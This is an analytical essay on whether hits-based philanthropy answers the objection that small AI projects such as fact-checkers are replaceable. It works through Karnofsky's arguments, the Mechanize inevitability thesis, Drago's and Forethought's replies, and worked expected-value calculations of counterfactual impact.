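# Hits-based funding as a reply to the claim that niche AI projects are replaceable

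## What hits-based funding is

In hits-based funding, a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to justify the cost of the whole portfolio. A hit is a project whose effect is many times larger than that of a typical project in the same portfolio. Some people doubt the worth of small projects in artificial intelligence (AI) because they think somebody else would soon have done the same thing. Hits-based funding offers the reply that even if they are right about most such projects, rare large successes might still justify paying for them.

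### The basic terms

A niche project is a small team or company that works on one narrow part of AI without a leading lab's money or computing power. An example is a team of five building a fact-checker for newspapers. Such a team may hope to steer the field, meaning to change which kinds of AI people build, or in what order, and not only how fast the field moves. A donor is also trying to steer if they pay for fact-checkers but turn down proposals for software that runs a business unattended. The fact-checker is an augmentation tool, an AI system that helps a person do a task. An autonomous agent does the task without the person, so it would find the error, correct the article and publish it.

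Some philanthropists look for projects like this. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, issued a *Request for Proposals* for AI that aids forecasting and sound reasoning. Its examples included fact-checkers and argument analysers, and a typical successful applicant would receive $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years of work. Coefficient Giving reasoned that AI companies already have strong incentives to build broadly capable agents, so it wanted to add "something that AI companies may not provide by default". The call closed in February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

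A project's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project, so it depends on what companies would provide by default. Suppose a fact-checker catches 100 serious errors in a year, and a large lab's assistant would have caught 80 of them if the fact-checker had never existed. The counterfactual impact is 20 errors. Replaceability is the share of the effect that would have happened anyway, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and in this example it is 0.8.

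Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Donating like a startup investor*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a coin toss with an expected value of $50 because it pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. By the same calculation, a charity with a 1% chance of helping a million people has ten times the expected value of one certain to help a thousand.

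### Karnofsky's argument

The approach got its name from *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay that Open Philanthropy published on 4 April of that year. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, and is a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Much of the essay explains to readers who admired GiveWell's methods why he was setting several of them aside.

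Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. The risky grant's expected value is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the safe grant's, and Karnofsky counts the two as equally promising. He is also willing to back work that is "more than 90% likely to fail", so long as the expected value is high enough. To match the safe grant, a grant with a 5% chance of success would have to prevent 10,000 deaths if it succeeded, and one with a 1% chance would have to prevent 50,000.

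As Karnofsky acknowledges, a funder who looks only at expected value has no reason to prefer the gamble in this comparison to the safe grant. He leans towards gambles because he suspects that philanthropy is a "hits business", where a handful of huge successes produce much of the good and make up for many failures. That is an empirical claim, so a critic can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. The critic might argue that the results of giving are more even than Karnofsky thinks, or that nobody can tell a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths from a 1% chance.

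Karnofsky gives three reasons for the claim, the first of which is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm yields in poor countries, which many people regard as the start of the Green Revolution. He cites a common estimate that the revolution saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded early research towards the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term efforts to change the legal profession, though they could not predict the result. According to the political scientist Steve Teles, they changed it profoundly. If these accounts are accurate, a portfolio with one such success and many similar projects that failed would still have done very well per dollar.

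Karnofsky notes that he chose these cases for the size of their effects and leaves aside whether the effects were good. Admirers and opponents of the legal movement, for example, could agree that it was a hit but disagree about whether it left the country better off. The history supports the claim that donors can have very large effects, but a donor needs some further reason to think the effects will be good.

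Karnofsky's examples may also reflect survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy by its successes because the failures are no longer visible. He concedes this possibility in a footnote, but replies that he did not draw the examples from a huge pool. Before making their gifts, he argues, most of these donors would already have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This reply is only partly convincing, since it limits the number of donors within each issue but does not account for the issues on which equally prominent donors spent heavily and changed nothing.

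Karnofsky also argues from comparative advantage, meaning what philanthropists are better placed to do than other institutions. Even large donors have less money than governments or commercial investors, but they need not make a profit or justify their choices to a wide public. They can therefore fund new and unproven ideas, wait decades for a result, and tolerate a string of failures. Karnofsky concludes that donors are doing what they are best placed to do when they fund projects that are unlikely to succeed but have a very large upside.

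The last argument is an analogy with venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. Karnofsky cites *Black Swan Farming* (Graham 2012), in which Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, describes a business where nearly all the returns come from a few big winners. Graham concludes that an investor should care little about whether a company is likely to succeed and a great deal about whether it might succeed on an enormous scale. These two criteria can conflict, because an obviously good idea would already have attracted someone else. Graham adds that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad. Karnofsky thinks donors face a similar problem, dividing a fixed sum among projects whose outcomes vary widely, and that their greater freedom makes the approach fit philanthropy even better than investing.

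The analogy has weak points, including one that the grantmaker described when it announced its new name. Coefficient Giving (2025) observed that philanthropy has poor feedback and no single measure of success comparable to profit. Investors who choose well end up with more capital to allocate, but philanthropy has no such mechanism for rewarding good choices.

Investors and donors differ more in how replaceability affects them. An investor who owns part of a successful company collects the same return even if a rival would have launched the same product a month later, but a donor who wanted to change the course of events would have sped them up by only a month. The venture capital analogy may show that outcomes are very uneven, but investors' returns do not measure counterfactual impact, which is what a donor cares about. Karnofsky makes nearly the same point when he warns that a donor who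 funds what would suit another funder may be "moving only a little more quickly" than that funder, and so achieving relatively little.

### The rules it drops

Karnofsky tests each ordinary rule of careful giving by asking whether it would tend to exclude the biggest successes imaginable, those on the scale of the Green Revolution. If so, the rule doesn't belong in hits-based giving, however sound it may be elsewhere.

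The demand for strong evidence fails the test. Gathering such evidence takes sustained work and money, so an idea supported by it has usually had generous backers already, and a new funder is less likely to make a very large difference. Some activities, such as trying to influence policy or scientific research, are also hard to test in advance in a way that predicts results. The demand for a high probability of success fails too, because in Karnofsky's view a funder usually needs strong evidence before assigning one. Deference to experts fails for a related reason. A donor who follows expert opinion will tend to fund the same things as other donors, and early work that changes expert opinion on an important subject would be a good candidate for a hit. Karnofsky would still take it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue shared his view of it, but where experts disagree he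 is prepared to pick a side.

Hits-based funding depends on finding areas that other funders neglect, where Karnofsky thinks money achieves more. Critics of niche AI projects apply the same consideration when they argue that a project adds little if someone else would have done it anyway.

Karnofsky's list also allows a funder to take sides in a dispute. He has some sympathy for the view that opposing camps waste money by spending it against each other, but he expects many hits to come from changing social norms or decision-makers' minds, which invites opposition. He does not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Staff who think ahead to the public explanation may avoid grants that are complicated to justify, so at the time of the essay Open Philanthropy had them argue for grants internally and had other staff write the public version later. He also does not put extreme weight on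 avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. If the very few best projects have most of the impact, shutting out advice from friends who share his values could mean missing one of those projects. Instead of shutting it out, he relies on disclosure to decision-makers, a deliberate search for the best counterarguments, and the views of colleagues without such ties.

Finally, he accepts that the whole enterprise will look overconfident and underinformed, and that there is some real risk of its being so.

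An outsider trying to tell a good funder from a bad one would rely mainly on evidence, expert agreement, full written reasons and the funder's distance from friends. Until a hit arrives, a funder who has given these up will look much like one who is wrong. Karnofsky does keep some limits. He wants staff to state their doubts openly, study the case against their own ideas, and never deceive or coerce anyone to reach a goal. But these limits give an outsider little help in judging whether the grants are well chosen, and Karnofsky acknowledges that people who do not already trust Open Philanthropy will not always find enough in its published reasoning to take it at its word.

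### The approach under the new name

Coefficient Giving has directed over $8 billion through more than 6,000 grants since 2014, so it can now discuss its own hits as well as Rockefeller's. Its undated page *Hits-Based Giving* reworks the 2016 essay, keeping the comparison of 500 deaths with 5,000 and all three of Karnofsky's grounds. It adds a fourth ground, that risky ideas tend to be underfunded, since an idea with strong evidence and obvious appeal has probably already found funders. In the list of historical successes, it replaces the conservative legal movement with Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the nonprofit March of Dimes funded despite scientific scepticism and which far fewer people would call a bad result.

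The new version is more cautious. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates tend to be too optimistic, and says this can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper. If a funder puts the chance of preventing 5,000 deaths at 10% but the true figure is 5%, the riskier grant prevents 250 deaths in expectation, half the 500 that the safer grant is certain to prevent. Coefficient Giving also turns down projects when it is not sure what success would look like. This condition is not on Karnofsky's list of dropped rules, but it limits how vague a bet can be.

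Alexander Berger, the chief executive, described a similar shift in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He once expected the most cost-effective grants to be either very safe or very speculative, with little worth funding in between. He now thinks excellent grants can be found at any level of risk, including in medium-risk policy advocacy and scientific research. On that view, hits-based giving is one good strategy among several, and a funder who turns down a speculative project is not necessarily making a mistake.

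The grantmaker still cites improbable bets that succeeded. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000, made in 2019 to a side project by students who wanted a summer programme in AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, began with a cohort of five fellows and today takes around 100 in each of several cohorts a year. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments. Its funding for gene-drive technology against malaria has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic-preparedness spending that its grantees argued for was never authorised. Coefficient Giving does not compare the total gains and losses, so these cases illustrate the strategy but do not show that the hits have made up for the misses.

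Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant in this area now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. EA Funds has announced a Transformative AI Fund that it calls "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". This somewhat weakens the argument from neglect, because the more funders look for odd and early AI projects, the likelier it is that one of them would have funded a given project anyway. The effect is strongest in AI safety research, where most of this money is going. The closure of Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund suggests that it is weaker for tools that help people reason. For those tools, the likelier substitute is a large AI company that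 builds the same thing.

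## Why a niche AI project may be replaceable

Suppose that newspapers adopt a small team's fact-checker and it works well. A critic could still doubt that the team made much difference. A large AI company might have released a similar tool a few months later, or autonomous agents might soon check and correct articles without any journalist, so that the tool matters only briefly. People who call niche projects replaceable often make both claims at once, but each needs its own evidence.

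### The Mechanize argument

Mechanize is a startup whose founders, two of whom had run the research group Epoch AI, set out to automate all work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that anyone really chooses between building agents and building tools that assist people. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody can make it before its prerequisites exist.
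2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody usually makes the invention soon, and often several people do so independently.
3. When a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail, though they may delay it.
4. In the long run, AI that does a whole job will have such an advantage over AI that helps a person do it.

Some argue that companies will automate whole jobs regardless of what any one group decides, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or leave it to others. If so, a team building tools that augment workers would change little.

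The evidence for the first two premises is historical. Nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once an invention becomes possible, several people often make it at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and neither knew of the other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions to be explained. For AI, they infer from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

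These cases make it plausible that somebody else would have had a given idea, but only examining a single success closely can show whether a substitute was coming. An inventor's counterfactual impact also depends on how far behind the rival was. If a rival files on the same day, the inventor can claim almost none. A two-year lead leaves room for more, since it is as long as the longest of the typical grants that Coefficient Giving offered for reasoning tools.

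To support the third premise, Barnett and colleagues contrast nuclear power with nuclear weapons. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources could replace it at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century failed, and so did American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they reply that it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence of an exception.

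In all of these cases, governments tried to stop or restrict something. A donor who pays for fact-checkers is adding something and does not need to prevent anyone from building agents. The history of failed bans is therefore evidence about whether agents will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence that the fact-checkers would have arrived just as soon without the donor.

The fourth premise rests on an example about cleaning rooms. A worker given a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can clean more rooms but still has to be in each one, so cleaning a thousand rooms at once takes a thousand workers. If a robot can clean a room by itself, a manufacturer can build a thousand of them and no workers are needed. Barnett and colleagues think this holds for virtually every job.

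Something like this limit has appeared at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This supports the premise that relying on people limits output. But employees responded by building augmentation tools that make the agents' work easier to see and monitor. Automation may keep creating demand for such tools as long as anyone wants a person to check the results.

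Even if the fourth premise is true, it only limits how long an augmentation tool will be useful. A tool that is replaced after ten years has still helped people for those ten years. To show that its developers made no difference in that time, the critic has to argue that someone else would have built a similar tool.

### The idea, the team and the funder

A critic who says that "someone else would have done it" may mean that someone else would have had the idea, that another team could have built the tool, or that another funder would have paid for it. One of these can be true without the others. Many people have thought of software that checks claims, but a version that editors trust may need a team that knows newsrooms, and several funders might compete to support that team, or none might be interested.

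Merton's multiple discoveries are mostly evidence that different people come up with the same ideas. Many people can have an idea without any of them carrying it out, so a common idea does not make the team replaceable. Founders deciding whether to spend two years on a project mainly need to know who else would build it. A donor also needs to know whether the founders would have found the money elsewhere.

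Suppose there is a 60% chance that another funder would have backed the team and, if none had, a 50% chance that a different team would have built an equally good tool at the same time. The founders' replaceability is 0.5. The donor's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, because the tool would exist without the donor's money if either another funder or another team came forward. The founders therefore have a 50% chance of making a difference, while the donor has a 20% chance.

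The numbers are invented, but they show why praising a team doesn't fully answer the objection. Funding a brilliant team that has several offers of money has little counterfactual impact. A donor has more impact by funding a team that everyone else has turned down, unless a company is about to release the same product.

### How a project's effect disappears

The research organisation Forethought wants many more people to build AI tools for tasks such as forecasting and negotiation, which it thinks could help humanity avoid catastrophe. But its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) give a more detailed account of replacement, describing four processes that can shrink or cancel the benefit of speeding up a tool's development.

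The simplest reason a niche AI project may be replaceable is that companies already sell similar products. For example, programmers will pay for an assistant that suggests code, and several large companies sell one, so a donor who funds another adds very little. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) estimates that outsiders may be able to bring forward the most obviously profitable applications by only a few weeks or months.

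Companies may also cut back their own work when a donor funds something similar. For example, a donor might pay ten engineers to build a free assistant that explains tenancy agreements to renters. A company that had planned to sell a similar product might then expect few customers and move eight engineers to something else. The donor would have paid for ten engineers but increased the total number doing this work by only two. Forethought adds that such an adjustment may take a year or two, during which the renters are better off. But if the donor then stops paying, the company may return and progress may fall back to its old path.

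Third, later AI systems can redo today's work with far less effort. Suppose a team spends a year programming an argument analyser, which maps how the claims in a policy report support one another. If an AI agent could write an equivalent in an afternoon a year after the team finishes, the team's work gives users the tool at most a year earlier.

AI-written code has made this much more likely since Forethought described it. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic does not specify what counts as a contribution. The company also estimates that its model now leads about a quarter of its research and development, according to *Anthropic says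 Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

Forty-five times as much code does not mean 45 times as much useful software, and an AI company probably gains more from its own models than most employers do. Still, faster programming is bad for any project whose main asset is a program that was hard to write. Suppose a rival notices the argument analyser on its release, takes six months to decide to copy it, and needs another 12 to write its own version. The team has a lead of 18 months. If agents cut the writing to one month, the lead falls to seven. Faster programming cannot shorten it much further, because the rival spends six of those months deciding whether to copy the product. Nor does faster programming by itself give the rival a trusted name or years of records from real users. The niche team can also build more on the same grant, but a donor's counterfactual impact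 depends on the team's lead, which has shrunk.

A donor who discounts a project because AI will do the work later should discount the alternatives in the same way. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes this point about research into preventing suffering on a vast scale, which some people think adds little because well-behaved AI systems could take it over. The post replies that leading AI companies also plan to hand over much of the work of making AI safe, so the same discount applies there. It also argues for doing some of the work early, because people who have practised a task can recognise good work by an AI, provide examples to train it on, and learn how hard the problem is while there is still time to change plans. These reasons apply to an argument analyser if the team keeps careful records of good and bad analyses, but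 only weakly if it produces just an interface.

The last process is a change in the technology that a tool depends on. Forethought's example is automated translation, where deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, made earlier generations of tools obsolete. Even if nobody copies a project, years of work on grammatical rules can lose their value because a new method does not use them. Forethought suggests aiming for benefits that arrive soon, while the near future is fairly predictable, or producing things that survive a change of method. A collection of translated sentences could have helped to train the newer systems, whereas software written around the quirks of one model is likely to become useless when that model is replaced.

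### Drago's replies

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. Drago accepts that physics and economic incentives shape what people invent, but argues that they leave more than one path open. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that works on AI models aligned to individual users. Mechanize also had a commercial interest in its opposing view, and its essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

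Barnett and colleagues can consistently call full automation inevitable and still recruit people to work on it, because they say people can hasten it and they think that would be desirable. Drago is therefore too quick to conclude that their advertisement undermines their argument on the grounds that nobody would need to recruit for something inevitable. But their reason for hiring is that effort affects how soon a technology arrives, and builders of augmentation tools can rely on the same fact.

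A better argument comes from inventions that people had but did not use. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, although they built wide, straight roads. Historians sometimes explain this by saying that they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also points to a mechanical computer that the Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

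If he is right, prerequisites are not enough to bring an invention into use, and the delay can last for centuries. This weakens the claim that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. It matters less for the narrower claim about technologies with an overwhelming advantage, since the wheelbarrow may not have had one. Drago objects that this narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any neglected technology that its advantage was not decisive. The objection is fair, and Barnett and colleagues would need to say in advance which technologies qualify. But a donor can learn little about AI in 2026 from the neglect of the wheel. Rich AI companies now watch one another closely and search for anything that works, so a delay of months is a more reasonable guess than one of centuries.

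Drago models steering mainly on solar power. For a long time solar panels could not compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments and investors supported them anyway, and as production grew, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. Drago expects something similar for augmentation tools. Individuals who might buy help with their work outnumber large firms looking to automate it, and individuals adopt new products faster. Companies that serve them could therefore learn faster.

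Solar power is a real case of people making a losing technology competitive, but the comparison has three weaknesses. A solar panel and a coal plant both produce electricity, so a buyer can switch from one to the other once the prices match. Barnett and colleagues deny that assistance and automation are interchangeable in this way, because a tool always needs a user. Augmentation tools and autonomous agents also often run on the same underlying models, so what a company learns from helping accountants could later help it replace them. Finally, solar power needed far larger subsidies than any niche project can offer, so it is a better precedent for public policy than for a $500,000 grant.

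In October 2025, Drago could write that both sides agreed augmentation was then the more useful kind of AI. A year later, the agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as the staff. Any head start for augmentation tools has shrunk, at least at that company.

Drago's argument from scarce talent concerns the team rather than the idea. He says that few people can push the frontier of AI forward, and cites reports that one researcher turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. If so, it matters a great deal where these people choose to work. Mechanize's later history offers some support. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported in August that Google was in talks over a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported the following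 month that Google had finished hiring the startup's staff.

Google would be unlikely to discuss such a sum for people it could easily find elsewhere. But the price reflects what the team is worth to Google, which, like an investor's return, does not measure counterfactual impact. The deal also shows how a niche project can lose a scarce team, since a donor cannot match such an offer. The kinds of people who are scarce may also be changing. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. This suggests that a team whose strength is knowing what newspapers need would be harder to replace than one whose strength is programming.

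Finally, Drago predicts that as companies automate jobs, workers will pay for tools that keep them employable, much as the spread of fast food helps to sell weight-loss drugs. He calls these countermarkets. If millions of people want to buy such tools, that is good for investors, but it also gives companies a strong reason to build them, which makes a donor's contribution more replaceable.

Drago answers that the market may come too late. People can pay for augmentation only while they earn wages, so if automation eliminates enough jobs first, demand collapses and augmentation may never become competitive. This argument relies on path dependence, in which early events affect which option prevails later. It gives donors a reason to act before customers appear, but only if tools built now survive until demand grows and companies would not have built them in time. Drago admits that his vision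 and Mechanize's are both extremely speculative, and that he cannot guarantee success.

Other critics of Mechanize reply that a few extreme events shape history, a claim that depends on how unevenly influence is spread.

### What long-run inevitability leaves open

Forethought's replies to its own list are more modest than Drago's. Forethought finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. It recommends choosing tools that companies have little incentive to build, which outsiders might bring forward by many months or even years, and tools for which arriving slightly earlier would matter.

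The advice about incentives needs some care because products can earn little for different reasons. A fact-checker may earn little because its benefits go to readers who never buy it, in which case a donor can fund work that companies will not. Another tool may earn little because nobody wants to use it, and a donor who funds that one will be hard to replace but have almost no effect. Low revenue also makes a project fragile, since it needs new grants when the first runs out. One solution Forethought mentions is to demonstrate that a tool is valuable so that companies adopt it. Imitation then spreads the benefit, and the donor can take credit for how much sooner it arrived.

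A short lead matters most when it changes the order of events. Suppose software that can forge convincing court records will appear in June, and a tool for detecting the forgeries would normally follow in September. A project that delivers the detector in May gains only four months, but courts have it before the forgeries start instead of three months after. Forethought argues that such reversals are more likely while AI is advancing quickly, because a few months can then separate very different levels of capability. But the team has to guess when the threat will arrive before starting work. Rapid progress also means that others can easily repeat the work sooner and that it becomes obsolete sooner, so a detector that arrives a year early may no longer work when courts need it.

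One can accept most of the Mechanize argument and still think it matters when and how full automation arrives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, compares full automation to the end of British rule overseas. The United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if nobody could have prevented independence, people could have made the transition better or worse. Barnett and colleagues themselves concede that societies may delay or regulate a powerful technology.

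How much this leaves open depends partly on how far away full automation is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) gives Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation as 2040. Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay and now works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. His opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Artificial general intelligence is not quite the same as full automation, but the comparison suggests that Erdil's timeline has shortened.

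If Erdil's median forecast is right, augmentation tools could be useful for about 13 more years. The fact-checker that catches 20 errors a year that a large lab's assistant would have missed could then prevent 260 errors before automation overtakes it, or about 20 if automation arrives at the end of 2027. But the estimate of 260 assumes that the lab's assistant never improves. If the assistant could catch all the same errors after one year, the fact-checker's counterfactual impact would be 20 errors under either forecast.

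## The reply and its arithmetic

The reply that a few hits can justify funding many replaceable projects is a reconstruction, since no single text contains all of it. It combines the general case for hits-based funding with the claim by some of Mechanize's critics that a few people and events have an outsized effect on history.

### The premises

The reply needs five premises:

1. Influence on technology has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total.
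2. Some niche projects can be among those extreme cases.
3. The hits are not fully replaceable.
4. Funders can find enough hits to pay for the failures.
5. Harmful hits do not cancel out the good ones.

If all five premises are true, a portfolio of niche projects can repay its cost even though most of its projects make no difference. The critic's observation about most projects is consistent with all five, so the critic has to argue against at least one of them directly.

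*Human agency at stake*, a post in the debate about Mechanize, agrees that a handful of people have had outsized influence but argues that technologies serving the same need converge over time. Mesopotamian scribes and East Asian calligraphers recorded language in different ways, for example, but the world later settled on movable type and then on digital text. If the post is right, a few people may have made most of the great inventions without changing which inventions the world ended up with. Someone could therefore accept heavy tails and still doubt that hits are hard to replace. The premise about heavy tails has to concern counterfactual impact, which a list of famous inventors does not establish. The post does say that people can choose where, how fast and for whose benefit they deploy a technology, so a project might still be hard to replace if it mainly affects how people use AI.

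### What one project is worth

Let p be the chance that a project becomes a hit, V the value of a hit to society, and r the replaceability of hits. Then:

expected value per project = p × V × (1 − r)

Multiplying p by V gives the gross expectation, which is the project's worth if nobody else could have produced the same result. Multiplying by 1 − r removes the part that would have happened anyway. The formula assigns no value to anything short of a hit, and V must be an average that includes harmful hits.

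Suppose each project costs $0.2 million and has a 2% chance of becoming a hit worth $100 million. Before any discount for replaceability, the expected value is 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million, ten times the cost. The funder breaks even if replaceability removes nine tenths of that value (r = 0.9).

| Replaceability of hits (r) | Expected value per project | Return on $0.2 million |
|---|---|---|
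| 0 | $2 million | 10 times the cost |
| 0.5 | $1 million | 5 times |
| 0.8 | $400,000 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | $200,000 | break-even |
| 0.99 | $20,000 | a tenth |
| 1 | 0 | nothing |

It may be easier to think of r as a length of time. Suppose the hit is a fact-checker that benefits the public by $10 million a year for ten years. If a rival would have released an equivalent one year later, the funder has gained one year of benefits out of ten, and r is 0.9. A five-year lead gives an r of 0.5, and a lead of about five weeks gives 0.99. On these numbers, the lead of a few weeks or months that Forethought expects outsiders to gain on the most profitable applications is too short to justify the grant, but some of the longer leads it expects on less profitable ones would be long enough. The tool's total lifetime makes no difference as long as it exceeds the lead, because a longer life raises both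 V and r, and the funder still gets credit only for the lead multiplied by the yearly benefit.

Donors have to use their own replaceability in the formula, not the team's. With the earlier figures, replacing the team's 0.5 with the donor's 0.8 lowers the return from five times the cost to twice the cost.

Breaking even is also a low standard, since the money could go elsewhere. Coefficient Giving applies what it calls a bar for impact, the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. A funder whose bar is three times the cost would need r to be 0.7 or lower in this example. The other inputs are also guesses. If the true chance of a hit is 0.2% instead of 2%, the gross expectation is only $200,000, and the project breaks even only if its hits are completely irreplaceable.

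### Why the average does not settle the matter

Suppose two funders, Ada and Ben, each back 100 of these projects and get two hits. Replaceability is 0.5 for Ada's hits and 0.91 for her other 98 projects. It is 0.99 for Ben's hits and 0.90 for his other 98 projects. The average across all 100 projects is the same for both, just over 0.9.

Each funder has spent $20 million and has hits worth $200 million. Half the value of Ada's hits would not have existed without her, so she has added $100 million, five times what she spent. Ben has added only the 1% of his hits' value that would not have existed without him, which is $2 million, a tenth of what he spent. The ordinary projects barely change these totals. If each were worth $50,000, they would add less than $500,000 to either total after subtracting the value that would have existed anyway.

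A critic who finds that 90% of what niche projects do would have happened anyway has not shown that funding them is a waste. The critic may also not have looked at any hits. If 2% of projects are hits, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none.

Average replaceability can still be useful evidence. If large companies copy nearly every ordinary niche product within a few months, they would presumably copy a very successful one too, and a funder who expects hits to be different should be able to explain why. But the formula still uses the replaceability of hits, which the average only helps to estimate.

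At r = 1, the funder's contribution is zero no matter how much a hit is worth. It stays at zero even if the value of a hit rises from $100 million to $100 billion, which raises the gross expected value to $2 billion. At any lower r, a large enough hit will compensate for replaceability. With r at 0.999, for instance, the project breaks even if a hit is worth $10 billion. This calculation makes the reply look safer than it is, because it assumes that hits can get bigger without getting easier to replace.

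### Whether bigger hits are easier to replace

Suppose that a hit worth ten times as much attracts so many rivals that the funder's share of the credit falls to a tenth of what it was. A $100 million hit at r = 0.9 and a $1 billion hit at r = 0.99 then both leave the funder with credit for $10 million. Heavy tails help a funder only if 1 − r shrinks more slowly than V grows. Whether it does is probably the most important unknown in the calculation, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

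The Mechanize essay implies that large hits are more replaceable. If people always build technologies that offer a large enough advantage, the biggest successes are the most likely to have happened anyway. One of the essay's examples is the jet engine. Barnett and colleagues report that Hans von Ohain in Germany probably first ran his engine in March 1937 and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April, so funding whoever was first would have brought the first run forward by about a month.

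But Britain and Germany were at war two years later, and a German jet engine was no substitute for a British one. A rival's success replaces a project only if it reaches the same people. Rivals are drawn by the advantage to whoever builds or adopts the technology, whereas V is the benefit to everyone, and the two can differ greatly. Even the countermarkets that Drago predicts need customers who can pay. A fact-checker that mostly helps non-paying readers could be worth a great deal to society without attracting competitors.

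Large hits are arguably less replaceable because many of them began as odd ideas with few backers. Coefficient Giving's examples include David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which it began funding in 2017. Baker wanted to use machine learning to design proteins, but the method was unproven and he was struggling to get sustained support from traditional sources. His laboratory later built widely used AI tools for protein design, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Another example is farm animal welfare. In 2016 the largest advocacy groups had budgets of only a few million dollars a year, and companies were not competing to provide larger enclosures for hens because the animals could not pay for them. Since then, campaigns that Coefficient Giving supported have won cage-free commitments from over 2,700 companies.

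These are a funder's accounts of its own successes. Baker was already a leader in his field, so he might well have found funding a little later. The welfare campaigns look harder to replace, because nobody stood to profit from them.

Rivals also pursue only the opportunities they can see. According to Drago, most people inside OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Competitors who shared those doubts would have had little reason to build a similar product, but many entered the market after its release. OpenAI had far more money than any niche project, but a small team might benefit from the same pattern. Rivals start later when they doubt an idea, but they catch up faster once it has become a large, visible success. A team therefore does best if it can get well ahead before anyone notices, or if its users have some reason to stay when rivals copy the product.

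Most odd ideas are bad, but an odd project can still be worth more than an obvious one. Suppose an obvious project has a 4% chance of becoming a $100 million hit, with r at 0.95, and an odd one has a 1% chance, with r at 0.6. The obvious project is worth $200,000 in expectation and just breaks even. The odd one is worth $400,000, twice its cost. But if the funder has overrated the odd idea and its true chance is 0.5%, it also just breaks even.

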